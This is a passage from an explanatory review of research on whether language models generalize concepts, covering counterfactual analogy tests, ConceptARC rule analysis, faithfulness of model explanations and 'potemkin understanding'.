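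[6] [6] [ ]         [6] [6] [6]
```

In a separate test they replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out problems in which the digits increase or decrease, since symbols have no natural order. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

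Both models beat people on the original problems but fell almost 30 points behind them when the blank was moved. Relative to people, who did slightly better on the altered problems, GPT-4 lost about 39 points. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it had not misunderstood the format. The drop may have occurred because language models are trained to continue text, and the puzzle takes that form only when the blank is at the end.

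Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or the models. The models were therefore not sensitive to every surface change, and a tester who tried only this one would have judged them as robust as people.

The third set of problems used short stories. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, and wants to find out whether he is right. He can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver must decide which of two stories about a girl called Cindy is the better analogy. In the correct one, she suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and finds she can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The two Cindy stories contain much the same events, but only the first has the same pattern of causes as the story about Julius.

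GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 13 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders, so the order need not affect accuracy, and it has no bearing on which story is the better analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct stories often matched the original sentence by sentence, which could serve as a shortcut. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was only a few points larger, and with 18 stories the difference could easily be due to chance. People may have been relying on the similar wording too.

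De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the digit-matrix experiment with an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the effects that Webb and colleagues had reported. Altering the problems does not make those findings unreliable, but researchers dispute how far they extend beyond the original problems.

### Symbols in place of ARC's numbers

ARC tasks offer a very simple alteration, because the numbers that stand for colours are arbitrary. In an appendix to their ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues replaced each number with a symbol: 0 became an exclamation mark, 3 became @, 8 became ~, and so on. The test grid of the stripe task would change like this:

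```
Numbers         Symbols

0 0 0 0         ! ! ! !
0 0 0 0         ! ! ! !
3 3 3 3         @ @ @ @
8 8 8 8         ~ ~ ~ ~
```

The picture and the rule stay the same. A shortcut that keeps the first non-background character would still work, but one that depends on 8 being larger than 3 would fail. Beger and colleagues tried the change after noticing that models often relied on such numerical features.

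They tested GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They ran each version twice:

| Tasks | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1 the model lost about 14 points, far more than the difference between two runs of the same version. On ARC-AGI-2 it lost about eight points, or a third of its score. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the number code, or adapted them too closely to it. If so, their usual scores overstate how well they would solve the same puzzles in an unfamiliar form.

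The results on the digit matrices give this explanation some support. GPT-4's score fell by less than two points when symbols replaced the digits. Webb and colleagues had only recently invented these puzzles, so GPT-4 could not have had much practice with the digit version, whereas ARC's number code had been public for years.

But this preliminary experiment tested only one model and one set of symbols. Characters such as & and ^ have other uses in computer code, and a model may process them less reliably than digits in a large grid. Shuffling the numbers would help separate these explanations from reliance on the standard code. If 3 stood for red and 2 for green, the grids would contain only familiar characters, but a model that had learned the standard code should still do worse.

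GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when symbols replaced the numbers, so most of its success on them did not depend on the number code.

### Whether the gap has closed

For language models that answer at once, the gap was still large in the most recent comparison with people. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave short letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. Each problem appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers:

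| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did far better than the children on problems in the Latin alphabet and far worse on problems with symbols. The children were far from perfect at the original problems, but their accuracy did not depend on knowing the alphabet, so a solver doesn't have to be an expert to transfer the rule.

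Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for the letters one or two places before and after a given one. All four did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 did well at this task in all three alphabets and still lost 22 points on the analogies between Latin letters and symbols, so trouble finding letters in a list is not enough to explain its loss.

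*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline in a smaller Llama model, whose accuracy fell further as the alphabet differed more from the usual one. However, all these models date from 2024, and Stevenson's team limited each answer to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for written reasoning. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, especially with symbols.

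There is less evidence about reasoning models, and some of it comes from tests that changed more than the surface. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two of them on Raven-style matrices written as text. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 80.6% on the standard problems to 23.2% on altered ones, which had longer rules, a wider range of values and uncertain information about the figures. People might find the altered problems harder too, so we can't attribute the drop to a weak grasp of the same rules.

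If counting was the main obstacle, reasoning models should lose much less accuracy on shuffled alphabets. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models letter-counting questions, and their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Finding the interval between two letters is a different task, but a model that can work through a list step by step should be able to do both.

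The GPT-5.2 experiment comes closest to testing a recent reasoning model with only the surface of the problem changed, and it found a drop in performance. It is too small to establish how large the gap now is or whether newer models still have it. So no one has shown that the gap has closed, though the large drops for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

People can also fail when a problem's wording changes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models pairs of everyday reasoning problems that differed by as little as one word. In some pairs the change reversed the correct answer, and people and models often failed in similar ways. Other pairs framed the same problem differently, and both people and models answered inconsistently. A model that fails after such a change has not applied what it knows reliably, but neither have many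 people on these problems.

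## Comparing the answer with the rule the solver states

Two different rules can produce the same grid, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. Beger and colleagues therefore asked for the rule as well as the grid. Their study, first posted in October 2025 and since revised and retitled, compares people with three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on the 480 test grids of ConceptARC.

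### Collecting and sorting the rules

The models received each task either as rows of numbers or as images, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. Each reply had to state a rule in words and then give the finished grid. The team tested o3 at low and medium reasoning effort, and gave Gemini and Claude 16,000 tokens of reasoning to approximate o3's medium setting. The human rules came from the original ConceptARC experiment.

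Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, unintended if it fit the demonstrations but relied on another pattern, and incorrect if it didn't fit the demonstrations. They stress that an unintended rule is not a mistake. They set aside rules that were missing or too unclear to judge.

Sorting the rules requires judgement. One team member labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the group discussed any disagreement until it reached consensus. The researchers know of no objective way to classify rules written in ordinary language, so a gap of a few percentage points between two solvers could come from the labelling.

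### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Here is an invented task with the same rule, giving each object's colour, code number and size:

| Grid | Objects from top to bottom | Objects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue (1), 3 cells; green (3), 5 cells; cyan (8), 6 cells; red (2), 3 cells | green, cyan |
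| Demonstration 2 | red (2), 4 cells; yellow (4), 6 cells; blue (1), 5 cells | yellow |
| Test | yellow (4), 6 cells; blue (1), 4 cells; red (2), 5 cells; cyan (8), 4 cells | ? |

A person who applies the intended rule, which is based on top and bottom, removes the yellow and cyan objects from the test grid, leaving the blue and red ones.

In the real task, Gemini sorted the shapes by their colours' code numbers and removed the first two. On the invented grids, the equivalent rule is to remove the two objects with the lowest colour numbers. This rule fits both demonstrations because blue and red, which have the lowest numbers, happen to be at the top and bottom each time. On the test grid, it removes blue and red and leaves yellow and cyan, which is the opposite of the right answer. The annotators labelled Gemini's rule unintended, and Gemini's output grid was wrong.

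o3's rule for the real task was to remove all the smallest objects. In the invented version, this fits the first demonstration but not the second, where it would remove only the red object. The annotators labelled o3's rule incorrect because it did not describe the real demonstrations.

Claude used colour numbers in another task, where the solver has to output the middle colour in a row. A participant wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." o3 also stated the intended rule, in programming terms, as returning the middle element of a list. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. For a row coded 2 5 8, both rules give 5. For 5 2 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's grid was correct in this task, so its score did not show the difference.

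### Accuracy with text and with images

The next table gives the percentage of test grids that each solver got right on the first attempt, with the models at medium effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

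Given the tasks as text, o3 did slightly better than people, though people had seen them as pictures. Given images, all three models failed on almost everything without Python, and only o3 improved much with it. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, and o3 used image-processing code to compensate.

The standard scoring rejects correct grids that are in the wrong format, such as those with brackets around the rows. When Beger and colleagues accepted these answers, Claude's score with text and no Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, close to the human score. Most other scores changed little.

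### Right answers from other rules

The main comparison looks only at correct grids and asks which rules came with them. These percentages are for the models with text and Python:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

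About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. An evaluator who saw only the grids would have credited the models with using "top" or "inside" in many cases where they had stated a different rule.

The published percentages can also be turned around to show how often a solver was right after stating each type of rule:

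| Solver | After an intended rule | After an unintended rule | After an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% | 24% |

An unintended rule fits the demonstrations as well as the intended one does, but when o3 and Gemini stated one, they got the right answer only about half the time. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference from intended rules, since a model may be more likely both to miss the concept and to make other errors on harder tasks.

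Counting intended rules also changes the ranking of the models. o3 solved 363 of the 480 grids and Claude solved 264, a gap of about 20 percentage points, but o3 stated the intended rule for 275 grids and Claude for 276.

### What the unintended rules relied on

Colour numbers were a common source of unintended rules, but not the only one. In a Top and Bottom 3D task, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. Other shapes partly hide the bottom one, so its density tends to be low. The rule fitted the demonstrations and would have worked on all of the task's test grids, so checking Claude's answers on them could not have revealed it.

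Claude's rule would fail if a thin shape lay on top of a solid one. Suppose a plus sign made of five cells lies on a five-by-five square. The plus sign has a density of 5/9, or 0.56, while 20 of the square's 25 cells are still visible, a density of 0.80, so the rule would put the plus sign at the bottom.

The concept Top and Bottom 3D had the largest share of unintended rules. With text input, 71% of the models' rules that fitted its demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all 16 concepts. Few of the rules mentioned one thing lying over another.

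Other rules were long procedures. For a task about extracting an object from a repeating pattern, o3 described a five-step method that deletes the background, finds the shortest repeating unit in each row, and then does the same for the columns. The method isolates the right pattern in the demonstrations without any mention of an object. Solvers could also get some tasks right by luck. In one Horizontal and Vertical task, the only plausible answers were a cyan line along the top or down the right side, so a solver guessing between them would be right about half the time.

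Some unintended rules are closer to the concept. In an Inside and Outside task, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that is connected to the edge of the grid. An area is outside a closed shape exactly when a path can lead from it to the edge without crossing the shape, so Gemini's rule is close to a definition of "outside". Beger and colleagues treat it as replacing containment with a test of neighbouring cells. The rule would probably work far better on new grids than one about colour numbers, but both are labelled unintended. The share of unintended rules therefore measures how often models depart from the designer's way of describing a task, and is only a rough measure of how often they use a rule that will fail on new grids.

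### Words for objects and words for cells

For a less subjective measure, the team also searched 2,456 human rules and 914 model rules for words related to objects and words specific to grids. People used object words substantially more often than the models did, whether the rule was intended, unintended or incorrect. Object words became notably rarer in the models' unintended rules but not in people's, so people who missed the designer's idea were usually still thinking about objects. The models' rules often dealt instead with colours and individual cells.

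A second search covered words related to each concept, such as "enclose" and "within" for Inside and Outside. People used these words more often for 13 of the 16 concepts, though some of the differences were small. Beger and colleagues call these results preliminary because they chose the words themselves. The input may also have influenced the vocabulary. A solver that receives rows of numbers has more reason to write about cells and values than one that sees coloured shapes, even if both have found the same rule.

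### The intended rule with the wrong grid

When the grids are given as images, accuracy can make a model look worse than it is. The next table compares the percentage of grids each model solved with the percentage for which it stated the intended rule. The models could use Python throughout.

| Model | Text: solved | Text: intended rule | Images: solved | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
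| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With images, every model found the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid. Gemini found it four times as often. The researchers attribute many of these failures to visual errors, such as getting the grid's dimensions wrong, placing an object slightly off, or confusing one colour's number with another's. They identified such errors in 49% of o3's tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

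Python's effect on o3 supports this explanation. Without Python, o3 solved 5.6% of the grids from images but stated the intended rule for about 30%. With Python, it solved 29.2% and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Its accuracy rose by nearly 24 points but its share of intended rules rose by only about 10, so Python seems to have helped o3 mainly to read and draw the grids.

If stating the right rule shows that a solver understands the concept, many of the wrong grids were failures of performance rather than competence. But stating a rule may be easier than applying it. A solver that writes "remove the top object" and then removes the wrong one may have misread the picture, or it may have a weak grasp of which object is on top. The annotators had to decide between these explanations case by case.

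### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

All of these conclusions assume that a model's stated rule is related to how it reached its answer. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid that came with it. After they excluded unclear rules and invalid grids, the rule accurately described the grid in 98.1% of o3's text tasks, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. With images, the figures were between 93% and 98%. They conclude that the rules generally reflect the models' reasoning.

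The figures show that the rules and grids are consistent, but a model might find the answer in some other way and then write a rule that describes it. Each reply gives the rule before the grid, but a reasoning model has already worked on the problem by then and may have settled on a grid. When two rules lead to the same grid, a match also doesn't show which one the model used. For example, if a model keeps the top stripe because its number comes first, and then writes "keep the topmost stripe", its rule and grid will still match.

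Wrong grids are better evidence of which rule a model used. When Gemini removed the wrong shapes in the top-and-bottom task, its grid followed its stated rule about the sorted list. A model that had used the shapes' positions would have had no reason to make that mistake. The stated rules also help predict which answers will be right, as the 96% and 55% for o3 illustrate. This would be surprising if the models made up their rules afterwards without regard to how they had solved the tasks.

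In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an account of why a solver gave its answer. She defends their use because they reveal differences that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

### Evidence about models' explanations in general

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites earlier studies that found low faithfulness across models, and another in which features added to a prompt biased the models' written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation is unlikely to be a report on the process that produced its answer, because the model generates the explanation by the same process and has no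 access to information about it. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If so, the models in the ConceptARC study may have solved some tasks differently because they had to state a rule.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Another model then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

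(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, the explanation eliminates 30% of the errors (0.06 / 0.20). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

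Yet between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight ahead and explained that it would avoid active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

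It is unclear whether faithfulness improves as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text in a way that would change their own prediction about it. The success rate of these edits rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne's team found a similar trend in some open-weight families but no clear one among proprietary models.

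These experiments mostly concern judgements that weigh several factors, whereas a rule for a grid puzzle is a procedure the solver can follow step by step. Stated rules may be more faithful for grid puzzles, but a match between rule and answer within a single reply is not enough to show that they are. For a stronger test, researchers could follow Mayne's design by taking the rule a model states for one grid, choosing a new grid on which that rule and the intended rule give different answers, and seeing which answer the model produces in a separate run.

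A model can state a rule accurately and still fail to apply it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), models had to turn arithmetic word problems into general expressions and then apply those expressions to other numbers. They sometimes misapplied expressions they had written correctly.

### Missing human rules and changing labels

The original experimenters did not collect people's rules after wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people who failed a task had found the intended rule or relied on an unintended one. This makes comparisons between people and models across all answers unreliable. For example, about 29% of all o3's rules in the text setting with Python were unintended, but nearly half of those unintended rules came with wrong grids, for which there are no human rules to compare.

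Restricting the comparison to correct answers avoids that problem, but 19% of the human rules were still missing or unclear. Of the rest, 9% were unintended or incorrect. If all the missing or unclear rules were too, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since people also leave out explanations because they are in a hurry. The difference between people and models is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Beger and colleagues call it suggestive and want further human studies.

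Each figure in the main comparison also comes from a single run. To see how much the results vary, the researchers ran the three models three times on 48 of the test grids, with text and without Python. The overall rates were fairly steady. For o3, the share of intended rules was 59.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. Individual tasks were much less stable, as these percentages show:

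| Model | Grid right every time or wrong every time | Same rule label all three times |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 54.2 |

On nearly half the grids, a model's rule changed category from one run to another. Some of these changes may be due to the labelling, because the annotators sometimes disagreed about the same text. But the grids o3 produced were considerably more consistent than its rules, so it apparently reached the same answer using different rules.

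A single unintended rule does not establish that a solver cannot find the intended one. Over all its attempts with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids, compared with 57% in one setting. In many cases, it could evidently find the designer's concept but did not always choose it. At least one person stated the intended rule for 99% of the grids, but that figure pools many people and does not describe any individual.

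### Whether newer models do the same

Newer models have replaced o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. Beger and colleagues did not test any later models on ConceptARC, and no one has published a full repetition of their rule analysis on newer models. Mondorf and colleagues tested more recent open-weight models on their larger set of tasks but scored only the output grids.

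*Reasoning Like Humans* reports that, in preliminary ConceptARC tests, current high-performing models remain much less reliable at intermediate reasoning about concepts than their final answers suggest. This agrees with the 2025 results, but a preliminary test can't establish how large the gap is. GPT-5.2 scored lower when symbols replaced the colour numbers, which is indirect evidence that this later model still used numerical patterns, although nobody labelled its rules.

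In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on ARC tasks, and had them write each task's rule as a computer program. The researchers could then check the rule automatically by running the program on new grids, instead of judging the rule's wording. They asked each question about a task in a separate conversation, so the model could not copy a rule it had just written. Models that wrote a correct program sometimes gave answers that contradicted it.

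## Asking for several uses of the same concept

A person who can state a rule can usually also recognize a case that breaks it, make up an example that follows it, and correct a faulty one. Odouard and Mitchell's criterion calls for varied problems about a concept, but those problems may all involve the same task, such as filling in a grid. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) varied the task in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asking language models to define a concept and then use it in three other ways. They also gave a formal argument for why a test that works for people may fail for a model.

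### Why a short exam works for people

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For a haiku, X includes possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where f(x) is 1 if the text x is valid under that interpretation and 0 otherwise. There is one correct interpretation, f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.

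No exam can cover every use of a concept. A short exam can still be enough to test a person's understanding, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding has predictable results. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine a learner who believes a haiku's three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of this learner's haikus will be wrong in the same way.

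Suppose, to keep the example small, that people have only three interpretations of "haiku" and that X contains only four texts. In this table, 1 means that someone with that interpretation accepts the text as valid:

| Interpretation | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-8-5 learner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
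| "Any three short lines" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that a person can get entirely right only by interpreting the concept correctly. If f is in F_h, the set of human interpretations, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f is the correct interpretation, f*.

Here the definition is a keystone set by itself, since only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. The 5-7-5 poem alone is not one, because a person who accepts any three short lines accepts it too. But the 5-7-5 and 4-4-4 poems together form a keystone set, because the 5-8-5 learner gets the first wrong and the person who accepts any three short lines gets the second wrong.

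### Why the same exam may fail for a model

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to accept or reject four texts, and the people in this example use only three. If a model might have any of the 16 interpretations, a correct answer about the definition leaves eight, and seven of those are wrong. One of the seven accepts the 4-4-4 poem as well as the definition. A teacher would have no reason to check for that combination, because nobody in the example who knows the definition accepts such a poem. A tester would have to ask about all four texts to be sure the model had the correct interpretation.

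A model has potemkin understanding, in the paper's terms, if it gets a whole keystone set right but its interpretation is not f*. Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that created an illusion of substance. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed the third line of a poem with "soft", where it needed a rhyme for "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not.

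Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can interpret a concept in exactly the same ways as people (F_l = F_h). It would be enough for every model interpretation to be one that people could also have (F_l ⊆ F_h), since a keystone set already excludes every wrong interpretation that people have. A single potemkin, where a model answers all the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept, proves that the questions were not a keystone set for models.

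Like any held-out test, an exam can still predict results on more questions from the same source. But a tester who infers from it that the model can use the concept elsewhere must also assume that there are no potemkins. This assumption belongs in A in Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula M ∧ A → I.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined. They chose 32 concepts from three domains: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the paradox; nine concepts from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers judged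 94.2% of the models' definitions correct.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where a model that guesses will be wrong half the time, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing would give a rate of 1. They left the other two rates as they were. These are the overall results:

| Task | What the model has to do | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
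|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether an example is a true instance of the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | Produce an instance that meets extra constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubling is easy to miss, and it makes classification look like the models' worst task when it was the one with the fewest wrong answers. (The conference version prints an overall rate of 0.44 for classification, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

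Error rates also differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct a game. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the first result is based on at most 11 answers and the second on at most nine. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of those about biases.

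Some tasks required more than an understanding of the concept. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random with set probabilities, and no player can gain by changing those probabilities alone. A model might have to invent a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with a probability of 0.3 in equilibrium. Player 2 must then expect the same payoff from either of two actions, Left and Right. Let a and b be Player 2's payoffs for Left and Right when Player 1 takes Action 1, and c and d the payoffs when Player 1 takes Action 2. The numbers have to satisfy:

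0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Payoffs with a − b = 7 and d − c = 3 would work. A student who understands the equilibrium could still get this wrong by making an algebra mistake.

The questions about biases concerned people who had asked a Reddit forum if they were overreacting. The models had to judge whether each person displayed a particular bias. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

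These explanations do not cover every failure. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It was then asked for a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been right, but its answer was wrong.

### Consistent and contradictory mistakes

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent misconception or contradictory ideas about it. The 5-8-5 learner is consistent, because they write 5-8-5 poems and also accept them as haikus. To look for contradictions, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they asked each model whether its own examples were instances of the concept. A model might give two words as an example of a slant rhyme, or near rhyme, and then answer that they are not one.

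The incoherence score is the share of examples on which a model contradicts itself, again doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time. The test needs no answer key, so questionable labels can't explain the contradictions. But the 5-8-5 learner would get a perfect score of 0, so a low score is not evidence that a model interprets the concept correctly.

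Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures reflect incoherent ideas as well as incorrect ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2% of its examples but misclassified 23.5% of examples and got 52% of its edits wrong. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes look more like stable misconceptions, disagreements with the answer key or trouble with a particular task.

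### Models that grade their own answers

The researchers also extended the idea to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and then grade each of its answers. The researchers also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version, to check whether it was approving everything.

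They describe the resulting potemkin rate as a lower bound because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model then approves. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading is wrong, and they count both as misunderstandings.

In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It also wrote a related question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered that the two people are third cousins, then graded this answer as incorrect. The answer was correct, because the two people share great-great-grandparents.

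The doubled rate averaged 0.62, which means that 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. The next table compares it with the incoherence score:

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
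| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.5. It should be positive if both columns measured how well a model's ideas about concepts fit together. With only nine models, the negative correlation could be chance, but it doesn't support the view that the two procedures measure the same weakness.

The figure is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade results from misunderstanding the concept. The researchers told the models to approve an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a model might reject a right answer because of a careless sentence in the explanation. A model might also fail to insert a real error and then rightly approve the answer, which would still count as a potemkin. The 31% is therefore good evidence that these models often disagreed with themselves, but weaker evidence about why.

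### People who can define what they cannot apply

Critics have mainly objected to using a definition as the keystone. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that students memorize definitions to pass exams without understanding them. It also says that the researchers offer no way to prove that a given set of questions is a keystone set, and that they did not give the tasks to any people. The post objects to the doubled scores too, but it corrects for this by halving the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

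Physics teachers have known for decades that people can state laws they cannot apply. Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques* describes students who could recite Newton's third law and use it in numerical problems. The law implies that two colliding objects exert equal forces on each other, but when a test question described a heavy truck hitting a light car, many of the students insisted that the truck exerts the larger force. When Mazur, a physicist, gave the same test to his own class, one student asked whether she should answer as he had taught her or as she usually thought about these things.

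By the formal definition, F_h contains these students' interpretation of the law, so a correct statement of the law is not a keystone, even together with a few numerical problems. This does not refute the framework, which only describes what follows if a set of questions is a keystone. But when a model fails after giving a correct definition, a person might fail in the same way.

*The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* reports an experiment with results more favourable to definitions. People who had trained on definitions did better than an untrained group on questions about those definitions, including questions about new situations, but they did no better on questions about how the concepts relate to one another.

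Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection and simulated larger keystone sets. They required a correct definition and k correct classifications, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about using the concept. They included only models that did better than guessing. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 when they required only the definition to 0.40 when they also required four correct classifications. They call this a modest gain and conclude that a few more questions would not make the exam valid for models.

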